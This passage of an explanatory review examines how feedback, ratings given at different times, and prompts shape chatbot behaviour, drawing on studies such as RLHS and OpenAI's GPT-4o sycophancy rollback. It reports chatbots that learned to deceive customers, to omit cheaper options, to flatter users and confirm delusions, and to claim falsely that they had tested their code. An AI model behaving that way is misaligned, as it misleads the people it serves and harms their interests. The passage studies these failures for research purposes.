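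Comments did not beat plain comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to choose the best of 64 summaries by the existing model. The chosen summaries were better than those from any of the models trained without that selection step. Selection took far more computation per summary, so this result doesn't show which kind of feedback is more informative. Combining comments with comparisons gave the 50.8% in the last row, although that figure comes from a separate evaluation. The two kinds of feedback seem to have contained partly different information.

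Some of the benefit came from revision alone. When asked to improve a draft without seeing a comment, the model produced a better summary 59.4% of the time. With a comment, the rate rose to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five refinements raised it to 69.1%.

Language models can also write the comments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), researchers trained a model on people's critiques and showed the model's critiques to people from the same group. With this help, people found more flaws, including more serious ones, and gave the answers lower ratings. They still decided which criticisms to use. A different method removes people from this step and has a model criticise itself against written principles.

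### Separate models for feedback and editing

The chip company Nvidia collected comments and edits on a much larger scale for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Some wrote two to ten sentences about how helpful an answer was, and others then edited the answer to follow those comments. The researchers trained one model to write comments and another to make the edits, so a new answer could go through both before a user saw it.

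On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests on which a language model judges the answers, one round of feedback and editing raised a Llama model's score from 62.4 to 74.8 and a stronger model's from 85.0 to 87.0. When the editing model had been trained without comments, the stronger model scored 84.5, slightly below its original score. On easier questions, editing without comments worked best. Specific criticism seems to matter mainly when an answer's flaws are hard to see.

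Wang and colleagues also compared their system with a simpler use of a reward model, choosing the best of 16 answers, which scored 88.5. Their system wrote eight answers and improved each with feedback and edits before choosing one. It scored 91.0 with about the same amount of generated text, and 92.7 with a better model for the final choice. In a small check, human judges rated the improved answers better for 16 requests, worse for seven and about the same for 21.

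A Llama model trained on the system's finished answers rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, without any feedback or editing during use. As with the simulated writers, though, these tests didn't measure whether people would still approve of the answers later. The annotators judged helpfulness from the text in front of them.

Comments from ordinary users are less dependable than those from paid annotators. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' replies to a model's answers, such as requests for clarification. Training on the content of this feedback helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

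### Good enough to send

People may leave much of a draft unchanged because they find it acceptable, or because its wording has anchored them and they can't easily think of alternatives. In either case, their edits would be a poor guide to what they would have written themselves or would endorse.

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to do writing tasks where their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. The participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they supplied the details, received a draft from a language model and edited it for at least two minutes. A program compared the style of the texts. Editing made the drafts more like the person's own writing, but the edited texts were still much closer in style to the model's writing than to the person's own. They were also closer to other people's edited texts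 than to what the same person wrote alone.

The participants, however, rated their edited texts as just as representative of their personal style as the ones they had written alone. They weren't necessarily mistaken, since someone can be happy with vows they would have phrased differently, and an automatic measure of style may pick up differences that people don't care about. But the participants were approving their own text in the moment and could not see how much it resembled everyone else's. A company that trained its next model on thousands of such edits would mostly be teaching it the previous model's style.

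How much people change a draft depends on its quality. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners who wrote spoken descriptions of videos for blind and partially sighted people. They deleted more and rewrote heavily when the drafts were poor. Better drafts saved them time and effort, but the existing wording could anchor their edits, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies. This suggests that edits become less informative as models improve, because the remaining errors are the ones people tend to miss.

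A light edit can also mean that little was wrong. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers changed about 63 fewer characters in abstracts written by AI than in those written by humans. The study attributes this mainly to properties of the text, such as readability, rather than to beliefs about AI. Researchers with doctorates were an exception and made substantially more changes to the AI's abstracts. If expertise explains this, experts would want to rework drafts that look nearly finished to novices.

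Some of this reluctance does no harm in the theory of Misra and colleagues. If Ruth is equally reluctant to make a stiff email friendly and a friendly one stiff, her reluctance cancels out of the ratio in their assumption. It does not cancel if one direction is easier. Deleting a paragraph takes a second, while writing one takes several minutes, so a model trained on her edits could learn to favor short emails even if she only dislikes typing. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this among their paid editors. When editors ignored the comments and followed their own opinion, they shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened answers slightly. The researchers suspect that editors in the first case cut text partly because cutting is easier.

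Minimal edits also cause problems in training. The first version of Nvidia's editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear problems. Human editors keep most of the words in an answer, so a model trained on their edits can score well by repeating the answer it was given. The researchers fixed this by fitting a reward model to pairs in which a good edit ranked above an unchanged copy or an edit that ignored the comments, then training the editing model against that reward model.

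Comments avoid some of these problems. Ruth can easily write "It should say when he'll get the report", even if the fix would take her ten minutes, and she can just as easily ask for a completely new email. But she is still reacting to the draft and may not think of what it leaves out. The people who found more flaws with the help of a critique model had evidently been missing some on their own. When they used the model's criticisms, they changed only 15.3% of them, which could mean that the criticisms were good or that people were now anchored to the model's wording.

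The model that acts on a comment also starts from the draft. In the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, 57.4% of the chosen refinements dealt with the main point of the comment, compared with 74% of the summaries that people wrote from scratch without being asked to follow the comment. The same annotators generally wrote both the comments and these summaries, so they probably had the same point in mind. *HelpSteer3* excluded answers from editing if most annotators had called them unhelpful, because those would have needed a complete rewrite.

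## Ratings given after the consequences are known

Ruth gives the assistant's draft of her email a thumbs-up before Tom has read it. If he takes it badly, she finds out the next day. Most ratings that developers use to train chatbots have this weakness, because people give them at the end of an answer or a conversation, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training teaches a model to influence a rater's guess about how things will turn out. A shopper who asks a store's chatbot about televisions will rate the conversation partly by how good she expects her purchase to be, and most of what she knows about the television came from the chatbot. Training on her rating therefore rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations, whether or not the television meets them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure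 stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let U be the total benefit that the shopper gets from what she does after the conversation:

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what she does, and r is how much she values the result. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count less. The sum runs from the end of the conversation to N steps later.

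When the conversation ends, she doesn't know the true state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). Her *foresight value* is the benefit she expects given her own beliefs:

foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

where b(s) is the probability she gives to state s after talking to the chatbot, and U(s) is the average benefit she would get in that state, given how she will act. The *hindsight value* replaces her beliefs with the predictions of a world model, a program that simulates what happens next:

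hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s)

The chatbot's claims can change b, but they can't change P as long as the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. They still affect U, because they influence what she buys, and a good rating should reflect that effect.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the three on sale has 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two of them did, while one trained with hindsight said none did. The paper scores a purchase as −1 if the product lacks the feature the customer needs, and as 0 if the customer buys nothing. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. A customer who is 95% sure the first chatbot is right, and buys the cheaper of the two televisions it recommended, would expect a score of about 0.9, but the purchase actually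 scores −1.

| Chatbot's answer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Two have 8K | Buys the cheaper one | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 | −1 |

Immediate ratings follow the foresight value and favour the lie. Ratings given after the television arrives would favour the truth.

How long a developer should wait before collecting ratings depends on how slowly the consequences unfold. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two chatbots by at most γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 per day, the error can be up to 90% of the largest possible difference for a rating on the first day, but at most 4% after 30 days. If γ is 0.99, as it might be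 for advice that could damage a friendship, the error can still be as high as 73% after 30 days.

### Simulating the outcome

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones on purpose is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues simulate them instead, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. A language model plays a customer and talks to the chatbots of two stores, which sell the same three products.
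2. After each conversation, the simulated customer reasons about what it has heard and either picks a product or leaves.
3. The world model works out what happens, for example whether the chosen television has 8K.
4. The simulated customer sees the outcome and chooses the store with the more satisfactory service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, either with DPO or by fitting a reward model and using reinforcement learning.

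The comparison method, which represents ordinary RLHF, skips the third step. The researchers trained chatbots for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, with 10,000 training pairs for each. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters simulated the customer and also served as the world model.

After reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, the smaller shopping chatbot earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its customers' average utility was −0.71, so they would have been better off leaving without buying anything. Training on hindsight ratings instead raised average utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model replaced the larger one as the world model, although it predicted outcomes less accurately.

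That fits the theory, because the chatbot gains nothing by deceiving a customer if the world model's predictions don't rely on the chatbot's claims. But the world model's mistakes still affect the training. If it wrongly predicts that a herbal remedy cures migraines, the chatbot will learn to recommend the remedy in good faith.

In the main experiments, customers learned only about the product they had bought. In one failure the paper describes, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. A customer in that position finds that the racks adjust and never hears about the cheaper model, so they have no reason to rate the chatbot poorly. Revealing the facts about all three products would expose the omission,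 but real shoppers rarely get that much information.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues also tested two of their shopping chatbots on 200 people recruited online, with half using each chatbot. Each person received one of ten scenarios with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the required feature and the price. The chatbot's answers came from a set written in advance. After deciding whether to buy, people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

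| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to change its training. Immediate ratings from the second chatbot's users were also more useful, because they correlated with the users' true utility, while those from the first chatbot's users showed no significant correlation.

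Training on immediate ratings led to a score of −0.16, and training with hindsight led to 0.43. If a score of 1 counts as full endorsement, hindsight closed 0.59 points of a 1.16-point gap, or 51%. The real share may be higher, because the best possible score is 0 when no product is suitable.

The study took people about five minutes, and they weren't spending their own money. The researchers had also told them what to want, so regret mostly means finding that a product didn't match the instructions. The simulated customer used in training seems realistic for such simple cases. In a separate check, it preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. But ten scenarios are few, and the check is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic for purchases that turn out well in one way and badly in another.

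Some evidence suggests that the honesty carried over to other subjects, although the training covered only shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The improvement on a test of sycophancy was much smaller.

### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

Sycophancy is unjustified agreement or praise. It can develop from immediate ratings even when no checkable fact is involved. For example, a user describes a business plan, the chatbot calls it brilliant, and the user clicks thumbs-up. The user won't learn whether the plan was any good until a year later, if ever.

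OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and the company began a full rollback on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

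Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it was deciding whether to release the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause it.

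OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By August, it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better long-term measures, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

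Return visits are a doubtful measure of long-term benefit. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by A/B test will favour models that keep people coming back, whether or not the models help them. In the two-selves model of social media, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a company can learn something from return visits that it can't learn from session length. But that assumes people can foresee whether a visit will be worthwhile, and someone who wrongly believes a chatbot gives good advice will keep returning.

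Even within a conversation, the timing of a rating matters. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot already in public use whose users tended to click thumbs-up at the end, while saying thanks or good night. Models trained to predict these clicks came to give higher scores to flattery. Users also seldom rewarded a clarifying question, instead approving the final answer, so the models scored long answers above questions about what the user meant. The developers stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

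### Approval and regret in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people worse off in ways they might later regret. They used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

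The paper illustrates this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts their beliefs. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment, which distorts their value judgement. Or they might ask it to write their public comment and then send a comment that doesn't reflect their view, which distorts their action.

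A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. They rated the potential severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion, or the user handed over moral judgements or many personal decisions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, at about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

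The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held across subjects, so generous ratings of personal conversations don't fully explain it.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a false belief and 0.018% showed a user acting against their own values. One group of about 50 people had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Another group of about 50 had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most in this second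 group still believed what Claude had confirmed.

These two groups help explain a difference in the ratings. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had acted against their values got far fewer. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such actions by the user's regret. The high ratings for false beliefs are a problem for any plan to collect ratings later. The shoppers changed their ratings because the researchers told them the truth about the product. If a chatbot convinces a man that his colleagues are spying on him and nobody persuades him otherwise, he will probably be just as grateful a month later.

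Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may also be high because people have a robust desire to defer. Someone who asks what to text an ex-partner may want an answer rather than a discussion of their values, and may stand by that wish on reflection. The researchers accept that deference isn't always harmful, as when patients follow a doctor's advice. It's impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right, because the ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how the same people would have rated a different reply. The researchers also saw regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed most of it.

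High ratings for such conversations don't necessarily make a trained model worse. The researchers tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. Users appeared to like such replies, but the preference model neither favoured them nor did much to select against them.

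### Asking people later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that chatbot companies offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Their example is a user who keeps asking whether someone is interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, but hearing it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating a single answer would not reveal this harm.

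Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train on longer-term effects, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to show that these features lead to better outcomes. The second is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third is to follow up with people and compare whole conversations by whether they led to regret or greater clarity. They suggest following up days or weeks later, only with consent, and using the follow-ups to evaluate models first, then to train them once researchers have validated the follow-ups.

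Advertisers already use the second approach, because a purchase may come long after a click. *DMRL* (2026) describes a system that uses past experiments to predict long-term results from early responses. The risk for a chatbot is that it learns to produce the early signs without the later benefit, as the shopping chatbot did when it left customers satisfied but with the wrong television.

Some outcomes don't need to be rated. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to make predictions using only information from before an event, then rewards it according to what happened. A second model may help establish the result, but it has evidence that didn't exist when the first made its prediction. This method works for questions with a definite answer, such as who won an election, but researchers still have to ask for ratings on questions without one, such as whether someone was right to change careers.

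A chatbot's lead in user ratings can shrink within two weeks. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), about 320 people set goals with a chatbot, with a questionnaire or in a control group. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the control on how readily people would recommend it. Two weeks later, the difference was 0.32. The chatbot still helped people make progress on their goals, so the smaller difference doesn't mean that it had no benefit.

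Later ratings have errors of their own. People may blame the wrong advice for a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports such biases in people who played games with several AI advisers and learned only at the end how they had done. Bad luck can also lower the ratings of sound advice. Many people won't answer a follow-up, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Anderson and colleagues concede that the data would be noisy and could invite intrusive monitoring, but point out that companies already train on signals such as engagement, whose long-term effects nobody audits.

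The chatbot may also change the person who gives the later rating. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes two experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 American adults for three weeks and assigned some of them to a sycophantic chatbot. If such a chatbot makes talking to people feel harder, as the title reports, a user might rate it more highly in the third week than in the first because it had made human company less appealing.

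Random assignment can reveal this kind of effect, which a follow-up survey of ordinary users would miss. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week chatbot experiment by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effects, although people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. They may have used it more because they were already doing worse.

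An easier alternative is to ask raters to predict the consequences. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked raters to imagine that a person followed each piece of advice consistently for several months, then to rank the advice by its long-term effect. This may encourage more careful judgement, but raters are still predicting, and one who believes a false claim will predict the effects as if it were true.

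### False beliefs, weak will and unexamined values

Hindsight is most useful for correcting false beliefs, but it corrects only those that the outcome exposes. The shopper finds out that her television lacks 8K, and her second rating reflects this.

However, the theory leaves out weak-willed people, like the gym member who signs up at home and turns back at the door, because its formula for U assumes exponential discounting.

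Suppose a man asks a chatbot at one in the morning to help him write to his former girlfriend. He knows how it will end, so he would learn nothing new from a simulation of her reply, and he might still give the draft a thumbs-up. At breakfast he would rate it poorly, and training on that rating could teach the chatbot to suggest that he sleep on it. The later rating helps here because he is calmer, though no better informed, so the time of day matters more than the length of the delay, and he might approve again if asked at one the next morning. A simulated judge would have to imitate his calmer self as well as predict what she does.

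He might also object to a chatbot that puts him off. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose in advance between an assistant that carries out requests and a coach that challenges them, and users could overrule the coach. That respects his freedom, but it also means he can still overrule the coach at one in the morning.

Hindsight helps even less when people have never examined their values. In the shopping study, the requirement for 8K was fixed from the start, and the second rating measured only whether the product met it. A woman who buys an 8K television and finds that it is 8K may give the chatbot five out of five, even if she sits too far away to see the extra detail. The problem is harder to detect in more serious cases. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude whether a partner was toxic and accepted its verdict. Someone who leaves a partner for that reason may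 approve of the decision a year later, but they may be judging it by standards they took from the chatbot.

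## Prompts that describe how one would like to act

A man who texts his former girlfriend at one in the morning could tell his assistant at breakfast, "After midnight, don't help me text her." He has then said in ordinary words how he wants to act, before he is tempted, so the assistant doesn't need a record of his lapses or a rating from him the next day.

Developers also write instructions about good behaviour, but on behalf of everyone who will use a model. The man's instruction only has to describe what he wants, while a developer's prompt has to make a model trained on all sorts of human text act like an ideal person or assistant. Researchers have tested both uses, with different experiments and measures of success.

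### Choices compared with written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people can put their preferences into words well enough for an AI agent to act on them. They recruited American adults online and kept 267, after excluding people who had pasted text into their instructions or written nothing informative.

Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, with figures such as the average payment shown on the screen. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They could look back at their 13 choices as they wrote. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers did not say that the new choices would serve as the benchmark, so nobody had a reason to make those choices fit the instructions.

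Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the new choices, one from the person's earlier choices and the other from the written instructions. The researchers also tried giving an agent other information.

| What the agent had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries where one was clearly better | 68% |
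| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from harder pairs. The difference between 71% and 74% is statistically significant, but it is less than half a question out of 13. An economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75%, so the agent used the choices about as well as a standard method would.

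Claude's instructions worked as well as the choices themselves (the one-point difference could be chance), so a text can contain nearly everything an agent needs. Ellis and Huang conclude that the difficulty for people is writing such a text. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. People used words like "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did. Some models write worse descriptions. Those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led to only 71% accuracy, but GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it worked from Claude's.

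The agent based on people's choices did better for 46% of them, the agent based on their instructions did better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the remaining 27%. Before making their new choices, people had also decided which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they believed was at least as good as the other, so the problem was that their beliefs about the agents were wrong. But nobody could have picked the better agent very reliably. Each question is worth almost eight percentage points, so for many people luck decided which agent did better.

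### Choices that are hard to put into words

Choices had the largest advantage among people who showed the patterns that Maurice Allais made famous. Suppose a woman faces these two pairs of lotteries (the prizes are invented, but the probabilities come from the experiment):

- A: $20 for certain, or B: an 80% chance of $30
- C: a 25% chance of $20, or D: a 20% chance of $30

She chooses A because the $20 is certain, and then D because the prize is bigger. The standard theory rules out this combination, as it did for the $10 and $13.50 lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck used. She then has to write instructions.

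| Her instruction | First pair | Second pair | Choices it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the safer lottery" | A | C | 1 of 2 |
| "Take the higher average payment" | B | D | 1 of 2 |
| "Take certain money if there is any, otherwise the higher average payment" | A | D | 2 of 2 |

Each of the simple rules gets one choice wrong. The third rule works. She may not realise that she follows it, but an agent that has seen her choose A and D doesn't need her to.

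Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such patterns per person, including the reverse one, in which someone gambles on B and then plays safe with C. A quarter of people showed none, and for them the two agents were about equally accurate. With each additional pattern, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the agent that had the instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent that had the choices. By these estimates, the agent that had the choices would be about seven points more accurate for someone with all four patterns.

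### When an ideal counts as an error

The agents in this experiment were scored on how well they predicted what people did. Suppose the same woman considers her attraction to certainty a weakness. She writes "Always take the higher average payment", but when the new lotteries appear, she gives in and takes the safer option in three of the 13.

| Agent | Agreement with what she chose | Agreement with what she endorses |
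|---|---|---|
| Predicts her choices perfectly | 100% | 77% |
| Follows her instruction perfectly | 77% | 100% |

Ellis and Huang's measure would rank the wrong agent first for someone who asked for an agent bolder than they were. People who wanted a bolder agent could gain by asking for one, because the researchers sometimes paid them according to the lottery the agent had picked, whether or not they would have picked the same one.

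This matters most for people with many Allais patterns, since the standard theory treats those choices as mistakes. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Some of them may also have written a simpler rule because they wished they followed it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were divided over the independence rule even after seeing how they had broken it, so an instruction that stated the rule would serve some people well and others badly.

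It isn't known how many of the 267 people described an ideal. The researchers asked them for their preferences, and "highest chance" sounds more like a rule of thumb than an aspiration. The success of Claude's instructions doesn't help to answer this, because Claude wrote them from people's choices and couldn't learn of an ideal those choices fell short of. Ellis and Huang say that temptation or a wish to look good could make what people state differ from what they choose, and that it would then be unclear which to score an agent against. This problem is probably worse for choices that involve more temptation than lotteries do, such as whether to keep using a phone at one in the morning.

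Testing the agents against choices people endorse would take few questions, because the two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the new lotteries, or roughly three per person. A researcher could show people those lotteries with the agents' picks unlabelled, explain how each pick fits or conflicts with their other choices, and let them decide which one to play for real money. People should see arguments on both sides, because in the experiments on Savage's rule some participants changed their choices to match whichever argument they had read. The researcher should also ask again a week later and score both agents against the answers that stayed the same.

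Products with access to both a person's instructions and their history already have to weigh one against the other. Ellis and Huang gave a single agent both kinds of information. When the instructions and the history favored different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. They think this reflects how the two companies train their models, but they did not test that explanation. This weighting could determine whether an assistant helps the man with the breakfast instruction text her at one in the morning because he always has before.

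### Fourteen conversations with an ideal assistant

The developer's use of prompts goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021). The models in that paper had only learned to continue text, most of it from the web and books. To make them act as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They placed this text before each new request, and the model continued in the same manner.

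The researchers then wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer. With the prompt, models picked the better answer more often, and larger models benefited more. The prompt also improved results on questions about harm, although none of its 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, and the prompt reduced the toxicity. It made small models worse at programming, apparently by confusing them, but made the two largest slightly better.

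*Aspirational prompting* means instructing a model to act as people wish they acted, rather than as they typically do. It is a loose label, not an established technique. It can refer to 14 sample conversations, a line such as "Do what a virtuous person would do", or a role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. The label also doesn't specify whose wishes count. Askell and colleagues wrote down their own idea of a good assistant without first asking users for theirs.

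### Moving a prompt into the model

A long prompt takes up space and computing time with every request. Training the model on the prompt's text avoids this, but doesn't have the same effect as prompting. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 and predicts 64 next, while a model trained on those numbers learns that such lists begin at 1.

Their alternative, *context distillation*, trains a model to behave without the prompt as the original model behaves with it. Training minimises

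L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, which doesn't see C. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

Suppose someone asks when a small museum opens. With the prompt, the original model outputs "I don't know" with probability 0.8 and a made-up answer with probability 0.2. Without the prompt, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The initial loss is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. If training changes the unprompted probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.03. It reaches zero when they match the original model's prompted probabilities.

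In practice, the comparison is between predictions of the next word or word fragment at every point in a text. The researchers gave their largest model the prompt followed by general training text or questions and answers from Stack Exchange. At each point, they stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely continuations and grouped the rest into one category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities. On many tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. Human raters slightly preferred the prompted models, choosing them about 53% of the time.

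Askell and colleagues expected prompts to have serious limits. One worry was that a model would copy the manner of an honest assistant without being honest about its own abilities, for instance by implying that it could book a flight. Their own programming test shows how easily this can happen. It had the assistant introduce its code by saying "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct", although no model in the experiment had tested its code.

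### Expert roles

Many people tell a chatbot to answer as a doctor or a senior engineer, hoping for an expert's answer instead of an average one. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took such requests from real conversations and gave them to eight models with and without the role. The rest of the first request stayed the same, including added rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

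All eight models broke these rules more often when they had a role, and compliance fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. The effect on expert depth varied much more:

| Model | Expert depth | Compliance with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Four Qwen3.5 models | +18 to +20 | −25 to −29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11 | −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8 | −20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | −17 |

In one example, a model playing a cardiologist wrote a more detailed guideline on heart failure but included a made-up reference. Ji and colleagues describe such fabrication as a general drawback of assigning roles, but their scores for it changed by less than 2.5 points in every model, and two models improved slightly. A language model judged depth from a checklist, so the gains show that the answers looked more expert to that judge, but not that they would have been better for a patient or doctor.

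Depth can also make an answer harder to follow. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions and found that expert roles made answers more expert but less clear. Roles did best on requests for advice, and in medicine and psychology. Plain prompts did better on conceptual questions in finance, law, science and technology, where people mostly need a short explanation.

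Giving a model a role often makes it less accurate on questions with a right answer. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that a short expert role lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. One small model correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

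Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) are less pessimistic in *Principled Personas*. They found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in a role could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Their attempts to fix this worked only on the largest and most capable models. The two studies used different tasks and models, but neither gives much reason to expect a job title to make answers more accurate.

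### Virtuous roles

A prompt that asks for ideal behaviour can work only if the model distinguishes ideal from typical behaviour. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested this with stories in which someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud committed by a stranger, a colleague, a friend or a relative. Six models answered three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it?

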